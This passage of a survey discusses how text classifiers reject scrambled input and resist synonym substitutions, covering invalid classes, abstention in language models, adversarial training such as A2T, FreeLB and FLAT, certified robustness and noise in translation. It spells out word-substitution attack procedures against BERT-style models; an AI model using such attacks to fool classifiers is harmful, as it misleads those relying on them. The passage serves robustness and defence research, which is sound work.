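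With this penalty alone, the score rose from 80.6 to 81.5 when the keywords were random words, and to 82.6 when they were the words that received the most attention in an ordinary classifier. Choosing keywords by their frequency in each category worked about as well, at 82.5. Accuracy on familiar categories stayed near 85% throughout. The choice of nonsense therefore helped here too, but only by about a point. Because the unfamiliar reviews were readable English, the test measured how well the classifier recognised an unfamiliar topic more than how well it recognised nonsense.

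### An extra label for nonsense

An even split of probability between the labels can mean either that a text is nonsense or that a well-formed text does not determine the label. Engineers remove this ambiguity by adding a score for an "invalid" class to the output layer, labelling nonsense as invalid and training with the usual cross-entropy loss. If the scores for positive, negative and invalid are 2, −1 and 5, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 5%, 0.2% and 95%.

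In this example, "positive" is still 20 times as likely as "negative". The classifier can reject a text without changing how it weighs the words in it, so success at rejecting nonsense does not show whether it processes valid text any differently.

Gupta and colleagues compared the invalid class with two remedies based on confidence. The simpler one needs no nonsense in the training data and rejects any text for which the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. They chose the threshold by trying many values on a separate set of examples. The other remedy fine-tunes the classifier for three more passes through the data with entropy regularisation, then applies a threshold. Each cell in the last three columns gives accuracy on intact text, then the share of nonsense the classifier caught.

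| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Threshold only | Entropy and threshold | Invalid class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31% | 83.40% / 57.95% | 86.11% / 89.22% | 85.44% / 97.10% |
| SNLI | 90.70% | 88.01% / 54.68% | 89.65% / 93.54% | 90.88% / 98.41% |
| QQP | 94.04% (doubtful) | 90.25% / 29.20% | 90.29% / 88.72% | 90.08% / 95.24% |
| MRPC | 89.46% | 89.46% / 36.82% | 88.24% / 99.43% | 88.73% / 99.78% |
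| SST-2 | 94.04% | 90.37% / 35.79% | 92.66% / 95.41% | 92.78% / 96.35% |

The threshold alone did badly, as one would expect when a classifier is almost as confident about nonsense as about intact text. A threshold high enough to catch much of the nonsense also rejects many intact texts. Gupta and colleagues applied temperature scaling before the threshold, but with two labels this can't help. Dividing the scores by a constant changes the confidence values but not the order of the texts by confidence, so a threshold can only separate the texts in ways that were already possible without scaling.

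Entropy regularisation lowers the classifier's confidence on nonsense, so a confidence threshold becomes useful for detecting it. Agreement between the classifier's predictions on nonsense and the labels of the original texts also fell, to 35% on average. Adding a separate class for invalid text detected more nonsense than the other two remedies on all five datasets.

### What rejection costs

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the invalid class gives the best balance between accuracy and detection, though accuracy fell compared with ordinary training by 1.87 points on MNLI, 1.26 on SST-2 and 0.73 on MRPC. It was essentially unchanged on SNLI. Because the ordinary classifiers were already quite accurate, these small losses increase the number of errors by about 15% on MNLI and 21% on SST-2.

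The loss on MNLI is more certain than the loss on SST-2. The MNLI validation set has 9,815 examples, so the loss there is about 180 extra mistakes, too many to be explained by the choice of test examples. SST-2 has only 872 validation sentences, and the loss is 11 extra mistakes. Retraining from a different random starting point could plausibly change that number.

The QQP baseline may be a copying error, since it matches the SST-2 figure to two decimal places, while all three remedies score about 90% on QQP. If the baseline is right, adding the invalid class lowered the QQP score by four points, more than on any other dataset.

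Whether rejecting nonsense is worth the lost accuracy on good text depends on how much of the classifier's input will be nonsense. If every mistake is equally bad, and giving nonsense an ordinary label counts as a mistake, then on the MNLI figures an ordinary classifier makes the fewest mistakes when less than about 1.3% of inputs are nonsense. Between 1.3% and 8%, entropy regularisation with a threshold does best, because it loses less accuracy on good text than adding an invalid class does. Above 8%, the invalid class does best. If wrong answers to nonsense do more harm than mistakes on good text, rejection becomes worthwhile at a lower proportion of nonsense.

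Accuracy on intact text also combines two kinds of error: choosing the wrong label and rejecting a valid text. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, measured rejections separately. They added an "invalid" class to BERT's labels and trained it on equal numbers of intact and shuffled examples. On MNLI, it rejected 1.36% of the intact examples and between 94.5% and 99.5% of the shuffled ones, depending on how they were shuffled.

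Even a false rejection rate of 1.36% can make most rejections wrong, because most text is not nonsense. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are nonsense and the classifier catches 97 of them. It would also reject about 135 of the 9,900 good texts, so an application that silently discards whatever the classifier rejects would lose more good text than nonsense.

The false rejection rate also varied with the model. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions often require arithmetic, a model built on older word embeddings rejected 3.15% of the intact examples, while two models built on BERT rejected 0.19% and 0.07%. All three rejected at least 94% of the shuffled examples. BERT's pretraining may have made it easier to tell unusual but valid questions from shuffled ones.

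### Does detection carry over?

All the nonsense in these experiments was generated by fixed rules, so a classifier could learn to recognise the patterns those rules produce without learning anything more general about meaning. The detection rates in the comparison of remedies are averages over the same nine transformations that Gupta and colleagues designed, so they don't show how well the classifier would detect other kinds of nonsense.

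Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier with invalid examples from one transformation at a time, tested it on the others, and found that what it learns from one can transfer. Transfer should work best between transformations that change text in similar ways. Sorting, reversing and shuffling all put words next to unlikely neighbours, so a classifier that looks for odd pairs would catch all three. Odd pairs would be less useful for detecting PBSMT, which strings together common phrases, or CopyOne, which leaves a single word.

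Al-Negheimish and colleagues varied the damage more gradually by shuffling the text in chunks of one, two or three words. Larger chunks leave more of the original order intact, and the shuffled text was harder for BERT to detect. On MNLI, BERT detected 99.5% of the hypotheses with single words shuffled, 97.4% with two-word chunks and 94.8% with three-word chunks.

Some of the missed cases may be valid text. When split into three-word chunks, "two men dance in the street" can only be reordered as "in the street two men dance", which is good English and means the same thing. The method would still label the reordered sentence invalid, because it requires only that the shuffled text differ from the original. Training on such examples teaches the classifier to reject readable text, so detecting 100% of them would be a fault. This problem mostly affects short sentences, because longer ones have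 many more possible orders.

The classifier also detected shuffling in texts from another source. Al-Negheimish and colleagues took the BERT model trained on MNLI and tested it on ANLI, a collection of inference examples from outside its training distribution. It caught between 93.9% and 100% of the shuffled examples and rejected at most 1.33% of the intact ones. When premises were shuffled in three-word chunks, it caught over 99%, compared with about 95% on MNLI. The typical ANLI premise has more than 50 words, against 16 in MNLI, so shuffling breaks the word order in many more places. This is a more limited kind of transfer than from one transformation to another, because the classifier had already been trained on the same type of damage. The researchers obtained similar results when they trained and tested an Arabic model.

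A classifier trained to reject nonsense might also reject the clumsy but readable writing of someone using a second language. The task in the CoLA dataset is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and about 30% of its sentences are not. After training with the invalid class, BERT rejected only 2.3% of the CoLA sentences, so it can't have treated every ungrammatical sentence as scrambled. But its training data included many ungrammatical sentences labelled "unacceptable", which taught it the difference, whereas a sentiment classifier trained on well-written reviews has no such examples to learn from.

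The ability to detect nonsense does not carry over to a later task whose training does not require it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues first trained BERT to separate intact Wikipedia sentences from shuffled ones, then built a DROP model on top of it without an invalid class. The model gave the same answers to shuffled questions as to intact ones. *Out of Order* had earlier been somewhat more successful by training on grammar-like tasks first, but Al-Negheimish and colleagues point out that accuracy on shuffled text stayed well above chance.

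Al-Negheimish and colleagues infer that an explicit way to flag nonsense helps a model, though entropy regularisation works without one. The successful methods all penalise the wrong response to nonsense while the classifier is learning the task itself.

### Language models that decline to answer

A large language model can output "I don't know", so it needs no extra label for nonsense, but training still has to encourage that response. Recent work on abstention mainly uses well-formed questions that the model can't answer, which is a related but different problem from rejecting scrambled text.

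*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading language models on a range of unanswerable questions. Recall, the share of these questions that a model declined to answer, was nearly perfect on one dataset of questions about things nobody knows but close to zero on another, and the models struggled on most datasets. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made abstention worse. This fits the diagnosis for classifiers, since rewarding only correct answers does not penalise wrong guesses.

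*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) changes the reward so that a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*c*, where *c* is a fixed penalty. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. For mathematics problems, the prompt also states the penalty.

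This method uses the same confidence threshold, but the model learns to apply it during training. The experiments use hard mathematics and logic problems rather than meaningless ones. A model that is confidently wrong about nonsense would still answer, unless its training included enough nonsense to lower its confidence.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention to individual training examples, cites earlier findings that models trained to abstain in one domain often fail to do so in others, and that further fine-tuning can erode the ability. Fine-tuning a language model for classification could therefore make it less likely to abstain, even if the training data contains no mistakes.

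## How can a classifier be trained to keep its answer when the meaning survives?

A classifier that rejects scrambled text may still change its answer when a synonym replaces one word of a readable review. To address this, researchers train the classifier on altered texts that keep their original labels. Most of the research concerns synonyms. Even a short text has an enormous number of altered versions, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to train on.

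### Random substitutions

In noise augmentation, engineers copy each training text a few times, replace random words in the copies with similar words, keep the label and train as usual. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, with four copies of each text and up to eight substitutes for each word. They then attacked the classifiers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines versions of a text to find one that the classifier gets wrong.

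On IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, a convolutional network with ordinary training withstood the attack on 7.9% of reviews. Noise augmentation raised this to 35.2%. On SNLI, where the attack could change only the hypothesis, the same augmentation raised an attention-based model's accuracy under attack from 40.3% to 70.8%.

Text length probably explains much of the difference. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ allowed versions. Suppose a classifier errs only when one particular substitute appears at one particular position. If eight substitutes and the original word are equally likely, a random copy contains that substitute one time in nine, and at least one of four copies contains it 38% of the time. If the error requires particular substitutes at five positions, only one copy in 59,049 contains them all. Jia and colleagues tried noise augmentation with up to 64 copies per review, but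 it did not prevent errors that required many changed words, and they could not reach high accuracy under attack.

Giving all synonyms the same embedding would prevent synonym swaps from affecting the classifier, but it would also merge words with very different meanings, because chains of similar words connect them. When Jia and colleagues considered this approach, they found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group. That group included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier could not work with the shared embeddings.

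### Searching for errors

Adversarial training looks for altered versions that the classifier gets wrong and trains on those. If a text has *N* words with *M* substitutes each, every position has *M* + 1 options, including the original word. Leaving out the unchanged text, the number of versions is

(*M* + 1)ᴺ − 1

A 20-word text with 10 substitutes for each word has about 6.7 × 10²⁰ versions. A computer checking a million per second would need about 21 million years to check them all.

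Practical attacks therefore check only a small part of this space. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues that produced "engineered circumstances", first ranks the words by leave-one-out, then replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important. The ranking takes hundreds of runs of the classifier for a long review. That many runs may be acceptable for a single test, but training requires thousands of adversarial examples, which must be regenerated as the classifier changes.

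Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a cheaper attack for this purpose, called A2T ("Attacking to Training"). It works as follows:

1. Rank the words by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings. As in input reduction, this avoids a separate run for every word.
2. For the highest-ranked word, look up the 20 nearest words in a set of embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. Discard candidates with a word similarity below 0.8 or a different part of speech.
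3. Insert each remaining candidate into the text. Discard any version whose similarity to the original text is below 0.9, as scored by DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.
4. Keep the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label, then go on to the next word.

The search succeeds when the prediction changes. It may replace at most 10% of the words and, during training, run the classifier at most 200 times per text. With 10 substitutes per word, the 10% limit leaves only 19,200 altered versions of a 20-word sentence. A 240-word review still has more than 10⁵⁶, so the search can easily miss one that changes the prediction.

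Yoo and Qi train the classifier on the original data once, then make three more passes that include adversarial examples. Before each of these passes, they shuffle the data and attack texts until they have enough adversarial examples to equal 20% of the training set. They then minimise the sum of two losses:

*L*(original text, correct label) + α *L*(adversarial text, correct label)

They set α to 1, so original and adversarial text have equal weight. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 97% on a review and 40% on its adversarial version, the cross-entropy losses are 0.03 and 0.92. Most of the correction then comes from the adversarial version.

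### What the search costs

Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler and 5,988 with A2T. Most of the saving comes from ranking words by gradients instead of leave-one-out, since that change alone reduced TextFooler's time to 8,760 seconds. A2T's smaller similarity model probably accounts for much of the rest.

Six seconds per review is still slow for training. The IMDB training set had 20,000 reviews, so 20% means 4,000 adversarial examples. A2T succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews against an ordinary BERT classifier, and at that rate it would have to attack about 9,300 reviews to produce 4,000 examples. That would take more than 15 hours, unless the attack ran on several processors or the limit of 200 runs shortened it.

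The attack also may not always reach the 20% target. After A2T training, it succeeded on only 12.7% of test reviews. If the rate on training reviews was similar, attacking all 20,000 would yield about 2,500 examples. Such a shortfall might help explain why Yoo and Qi saw no consistent benefit from raising the target above 20%. An attack that succeeds on fewer than half the reviews produces the same training data whether the target is 60% or 100%.

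### Robustness and accuracy after A2T

The table gives BERT's results in percentages. "Attack success" is the share of attacks with A2T that changed a correct answer, so lower is better. The masked-model variant, A2T-MLM, takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions for a hidden word. Back-translation paraphrases training texts by translating them into German and back, without searching for paraphrases that the model gets wrong.

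| Training data and measure | Ordinary | A2T | Masked-model variant | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: attack success | 42.9 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 33.1 |
| IMDB: accuracy on intact text | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 | 93.97 |
| IMDB: accuracy on Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 | 91.73 |
| Rotten Tomatoes: attack success | 20.9 | 13.2 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes: accuracy on intact text | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 | 85.65 |
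| Rotten Tomatoes: accuracy on Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 | 89.46 |
| Yelp: attack success | 25.4 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Yelp: accuracy on intact text | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 | 96.46 |
| Yelp: accuracy on IMDB | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 | 88.77 |
| SNLI: attack success | 53.3 | 15.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| SNLI: accuracy on intact text | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 | 90.57 |
| SNLI: accuracy on MNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 | 72.82 |

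Training with A2T made the A2T attack much less successful on all four datasets, for both BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy on intact text hardly changed. Yoo and Qi count the small increases as a benefit, but the one on Rotten Tomatoes amounts to about two of its 1,000 test sentences. When the models were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, accuracy rose in six of eight cases, always by less than a point. The largest change was a loss of 2.15 points, for BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on Yelp. The safest conclusion is that A2T training usually reduces accuracy little, if at all.

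Back-translation preserved accuracy about as well as A2T but gave much less protection. On SNLI, for example, it reduced the attack's success by 5 points, compared with almost 38 for A2T. Yoo and Qi added about the same number of texts for each method, so the amount of extra data does not explain the difference. However, they measured protection with the attack that supplied A2T's training examples, which favours A2T.

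They therefore also tested four attacks from earlier research. A2T training reduced the attacks' success rates in 30 of 32 comparisons, though often by very little. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB but only from 91.6% to 90.6% on Rotten Tomatoes, and it rose slightly on Yelp. The Rotten Tomatoes examples are single sentences averaging about 20 words, so A2T could usually change only two words in each during training, while TextFooler has no such limit. Hauser and colleagues argue that many automatic substitutions change the meaning, so the ideal success rate is not necessarily zero.

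Testing the A2T-trained BERT only on old adversarial examples would have made it look far more robust. It correctly classified 94% of the IMDB examples with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT, but when TextFooler searched for new examples against the trained model, it succeeded two times out of three. Training had corrected most of the errors found in the old model, but many others remained.

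### When the substitutes change the label

The masked-model variant lowered accuracy on intact text for all four datasets, probably because it picks words that fit the context even when they change the meaning. If "beautiful" is hidden in "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", a masked language model could fill the gap with "ugly". The altered review would keep the label "positive", and the classifier would train on a mislabeled example. Embeddings that keep antonyms apart make this less likely, although they can suggest synonyms that sound odd in context. Both versions of the attack use the sentence-similarity check, but it evidently does not catch every change of meaning.

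This also makes the variant's robustness results harder to interpret. Training on the variant's examples reduced its success on SNLI from 77.9% to 37.1%, but accuracy on intact SNLI examples fell by more than two points. Part of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore be excessive invariance, because a classifier that has learned to ignore real changes of meaning will also appear to withstand an attack that makes such changes.

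Yoo and Qi suggest that the same problem explains why RoBERTa was less vulnerable than BERT to A2T but more vulnerable to the masked-model variant on all four datasets. If some substitutes reverse the meaning, the better classifier will more often change its answer to match, which counts as a successful attack.

### Perturbing the embeddings

The search over words is slow because words are discrete. No word lies a tenth of the way from "beautiful" to "gorgeous", so the gradient can help identify which word to change but not exactly what to replace it with. But a computer can shift a word's embedding by any amount in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss.

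Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this approach for text. Let *s* be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long list, and *y* the correct label. They compute the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label and step in the opposite direction:

*g* = ∇ₛ log *p*(*y* | *s*)

*r* = −ε *g* / ‖*g*‖

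Here ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient, so the perturbation *r* always has length ε. Suppose a text consists of one word with the embedding (0.50, 0.20), the gradient is (−3, 4) and ε is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so the perturbation is (0.06, −0.08) and the new embedding is (0.56, 0.12). Training then adds the loss on the perturbed embeddings to the loss on the original ones. This approach needs no synonym list and finds the perturbation with a single gradient.

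This training would fail if the classifier learned embeddings so large that a step of length ε hardly mattered. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed variance.

The point (0.56, 0.12) need not be the embedding of any word. A vocabulary has a finite set of embeddings, and a perturbed embedding almost always lands between them. It may not be close to another word. Miyato and colleagues used embeddings of 256 numbers on IMDB, so a typical embedding has a length of about 16 after rescaling. After adversarial training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of 0.159, which puts two vectors of length 16 about 9 apart. An ε of 5 worked well, and that was the total size of the perturbation across all the words in the review.

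Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed the method as a regulariser, a way to reduce overfitting, rather than as a defence against attacks. It lowered the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 6.21%, whereas using random noise instead of the adversarial perturbation lowered it only to 7.20%. A review's word embeddings contain so many numbers that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the adversarial one. For an average IMDB review of 239 words, the component of the noise in the adversarial direction is typically only about 0.4% of the noise's length.

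The training also moved words with opposite meanings further apart. In the ordinary model, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because the two words occur in similar sentences. After adversarial training, it was the 19th nearest. If a small step could turn "good" into "bad", the classifier could not both resist that step and tell praise from criticism, so it helps to separate the two words.

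A variant called virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's output and penalises that change. This requires no labels, so the classifier can also learn from unlabelled reviews. The method reduced the error on IMDB further, to 5.91%, but raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the labelled Rotten Tomatoes sentences were too few and too short to have enough influence relative to the unlabelled data, so the model learned to keep its output stable at the expense of accuracy.

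*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) seems to offer a compromise by restricting the perturbation to directions that point towards real words. The restriction made no real difference to accuracy on IMDB, where the error was 6.08%, compared with 6.12% for the paper's own version of the unrestricted method.

### Several steps instead of one

A single gradient step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss changes in a straight line, which it does not. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, begin with the general form of the problem:

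min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*X* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

*X* stands for the embeddings, δ for the perturbation and θ for the classifier's weights. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that produces the highest loss with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to reduce that loss.

The standard method approximates the inner maximum by taking several small steps along the gradient, bringing the perturbation back to length ε whenever a step exceeds it. Each step requires a full forward and backward run through the model, but only the final perturbation contributes to training. FreeLB also uses the earlier perturbations. The backward run that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps and then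 updates the weights once. With three steps, it still needs about three times as many runs as ordinary training.

FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. For RoBERTa-large, the median result over five runs improved from 85.61% to 88.13% on the small inference dataset RTE, but only from 96.56% to 96.79% on SST-2. Even these small gains are notable because adversarial training on images usually lowers accuracy on intact inputs.

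FreeLB may not protect against synonyms, because with a small ε the region its perturbations can reach may contain none of them. Zhu and colleagues describe these perturbations as strictly stronger than changes to the text because they can reach points that no word occupies, but this would be true only if the region also contained the synonyms.

Zhu and colleagues' robustness test also perturbs only the embeddings. They measured how much the loss could rise near examples that all the models classified correctly. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.00030 for FreeLB. Both increases are much too small to change an answer, and they had kept the perturbations small enough that a reference model would still answer correctly. The result confirms that the output became smoother but doesn't show how often the classifier would keep its answer when words change.

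*SMART* (2019) combines an adversarial smoothness penalty with Bregman proximal point optimisation, which discourages each update from changing the model too much. The optimisation method addresses a separate problem, the overfitting that can occur when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a small dataset. *SMART* reports improvements on several benchmarks, including GLUE and SNLI.

FreeLB is still in use, but the training time it adds limits it. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for separating the logic of an argument from its content. With the smaller of two models, FreeLB and a penalty on inconsistent outputs both scored 57.53, but the penalty took less compute. For the larger model, the developers used the penalty instead of FreeLB to avoid multiplying the training time.

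### Giving synonyms equal importance

Adversarial training rewards a classifier for answering correctly on both versions of a text, whichever words it relies on. If "gorgeous" replaces "beautiful" in a review, the classifier may get both versions right by relying on "beautiful" in the original and "darkness" in the altered one. It still hasn't learned that "gorgeous" matters, and may fail when the word appears in another review. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, therefore try to make the classifier treat a word and its substitute alike.

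FLAT (feature-level adversarial training) learns an importance between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. During training, a word's importance is the probability that a random mask leaves it visible. After training, FLAT multiplies each word's embedding by its importance instead of masking at random. A word has the same importance in every text, so the method can't represent a word that matters in one review and is irrelevant in another.

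FLAT also rewards high entropy in the masks, which pulls each word's importance towards 0.5. Only words that clearly affect the predictions should move far from that value. Without such a term, the classifier can leave every word visible, as it did in Chen and Ji's experiment.

The remaining term is a penalty on unequal importance. For every position where the adversarial example has a different word, it adds the absolute difference between the two importances:

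penalty = γ Σ |importance of original word − importance of substitute|

If "beautiful" has an importance of 0.9 and "gorgeous" 0.2, the difference is 0.7. With γ = 0.001, the value Chen and Ji used for one of their models, the pair adds 0.0007 to the loss. The penalty is zero when the importances are equal, even if both are 0.2, so the prediction loss has to keep them high. It does this because hiding the words that reveal the review's opinion makes its label harder to predict.

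A classifier could give "bad" and "wicked" equal importance but count one as a sign of criticism and the other as a sign of praise. FLAT's penalty doesn't prevent this, so FLAT combines it with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels. Chen and Ji attack the classifier, train it on the original and adversarial texts, and repeat the process three to five times with new attacks.

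The table gives percentage accuracy under a new TextFooler attack after training on TextFooler's examples. AG News contains news items in four categories, and TREC contains questions in six categories.

| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, adversarial training | BERT, FLAT | CNN, ordinary | CNN, adversarial training | CNN, FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.72 | 5.60 | 12.41 | 1.98 | 2.53 | 37.07 |
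| IMDB | 3.84 | 23.28 | 28.35 | 3.72 | 16.04 | 32.62 |
| AG News | 11.84 | 30.67 | 32.29 | 8.74 | 15.84 | 25.18 |
| TREC | 37.60 | 40.00 | 55.00 | 45.20 | 52.60 | 62.20 |

FLAT did better than ordinary adversarial training in every row. Chen and Ji also tested a recurrent network and DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, and repeated all the experiments with another attack, PWWS. FLAT did better in all 32 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 14.61% against 14.44% for BERT on SST-2 under PWWS.

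Each figure comes from a single training run, and such figures can vary. For the recurrent network on SST-2, removing both the entropy term and the importance penalty leaves something close to ordinary adversarial training, yet this version scored 8.35% under attack and ordinary adversarial training scored 12.36%. A difference of about four points may therefore come from chance or minor details of training. Still, an advantage in all 32 comparisons is hard to attribute to chance alone.

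The same experiment suggests that both terms are needed. The full method scored 17.76%, compared with 9.99% without the importance penalty and 8.18% without the entropy term. Such a large effect from a penalty of only 0.0007 per pair is surprising, and repeated runs would make the result more convincing.

FLAT also kept some of its advantage when the attack changed. Chen and Ji tested the SST-2 classifiers trained on TextFooler's examples against six other attacks. BERT's accuracy was between 0.8 and 5.1 points higher with FLAT than with ordinary adversarial training. The convolutional network gained much more, with its accuracy under PWWS rising from 8.68% to 42.56%. All six attacks mainly replace words, so the experiment did not cover typos or changes in sentence structure.

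With FLAT, accuracy on intact text stayed close to that of ordinary training. On AG News, BERT scored 93.59% with ordinary training, 90.30% with adversarial training and 94.07% with FLAT. On TREC, FLAT reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.40% to 96.20%, which is six more errors on 500 questions. Chen and Ji chose their settings by accuracy on the standard test sets, which may make these scores slightly too high.

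Attacks could still fool both classifiers on most of the long reviews in IMDB. TextFooler changed about 69% of the correct answers given by BERT trained with FLAT. Yoo and Qi reported 66% for BERT trained with A2T, but the two results can't be ranked directly because the training data and the limits on the attack differed.

### Guarantees

Certified training can guarantee, for some inputs, that no combination of substitutes from a fixed list will change the classifier's answer. For each number in a word's embedding, Jia and colleagues find the lowest and highest values among the allowed substitutes, then calculate how far these ranges could shift the output of every layer. Training minimises the resulting upper limit on the loss together with the ordinary loss. Their best network was provably correct on every allowed version of 74.2% of IMDB test reviews, but accuracy on intact reviews fell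 from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long. The ranges also widen from layer to layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this method gave no useful guarantee for BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid the problem by training on random substitutions and then voting over many randomly altered copies of each input. If an attacker's substitutions can shift any label's share of the vote by at most *q*, the winning label cannot change when its lead exceeds 2*q*. With BERT, this certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, subject to a small statistical error because the vote uses a sample. The method needs many runs per input and loses some accuracy, more so as the random substitutions become more varied. With a convolutional network, accuracy on intact reviews fell from 88% to 68% when Ye and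 colleagues raised the maximum number of random alternatives per word from 100 to 1,000. Neither guarantee covers typos or synonyms missing from the list, and if the list contains a word that reverses the meaning, the classifier may be certified to keep an answer that has become wrong.

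## Does the protection carry over to damage the model was not trained on?

Certified training protects only against the substitutes on its list, and other training methods may protect just as narrowly. Researchers can check this by testing on a different kind of perturbation from the one used in training, by testing on errors people actually made, or by repeating the training on other models.

Testing a classifier only on the kind of damage it was trained on overstates its robustness, because it may have learned to undo only that kind. Suppose developers replace every "e" with "3" in the training reviews. The classifier would learn to treat the two characters alike and do well on new reviews altered in the same way, but it would be no better at handling swapped letters, as in "beuatiful".

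### Scrambled letters and wrong keys

The clearest early evidence comes from translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained networks to translate talks from French, German and Czech into English. They then damaged the foreign text in five ways:

- Swapping two neighbouring inner letters of a word turns "noise" into "nosie".
- Shuffling the inner letters gives "nisoe".
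- Shuffling all the letters gives "iones".
- Replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard gives "noide".
- Inserting human errors replaces words with misspellings that people had really made.

The table shows results for French from a network that builds each word's embedding from its letters. The scores are BLEU, which is higher the more closely a translation matches a human one. For each row except the first, Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training set with a damaged copy.

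| Training text | Clean test | Swapped | Inner shuffled | All shuffled | Wrong key | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swapped | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Inner shuffled | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| All shuffled | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Wrong key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
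| Human errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Mix of all shuffled, wrong key and human errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on text with wrong-key typos raised the score on such text from 8.26 to 38.88, close to the score on clean text. But it barely changed the score on text with swapped letters, which went from 10.52 to 10.56.

Protection carried over from severe to milder scrambling. A network trained on words with fully shuffled letters also handled swapped letters, since a swap is one of the possible shuffles. Training on milder scrambling did not protect against severe scrambling, and training on any of the three kinds of scrambling made the network worse at handling typos from hitting the wrong key.

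The explanation may lie in the network's weights. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on fully shuffled words made the weights nearly equal across letter positions, so the network came close to averaging the letters and ignoring their order. That average stays the same when letters are shuffled but changes when one is replaced by a wrong letter. Ignoring letter order also leaves the network with less information to identify the intended word, which may be why its score on wrong keys fell.

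Training on a mix of three kinds of damage gave the best average score but lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points. That mix included human errors, however. A network trained on a mix of only shuffled letters and wrong keys scored 18.71 on human errors, barely above the 17.42 of the network trained on clean text.

### Mistakes that people really make

Belinkov and Bisk collected the French errors from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the Czech errors from essays by non-native speakers, and the German errors from Wikipedia and language learners. They replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, which changed about 40% of the French words.

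None of the synthetic training helped much with these errors. Training on human errors did, but the training and test errors came from the same collection, so the network had probably seen many of the exact test misspellings. That network also lost almost 14 points on clean text. Since Belinkov and Bisk replaced a word wherever they had an error for it, the correct spellings of many common words must have largely disappeared from the training data.

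In a manual check of about 40 of the German errors, 34% reflected how words sound, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the study's synthetic methods removed letters or imitated pronunciation.

Correcting the spelling before translation was not enough either. Belinkov and Bisk accepted the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker and then translated the text with Google Translate. The French score rose from 16.7 to 21.4, still less than half the score of 43.3 for clean text, and the Czech score fell.

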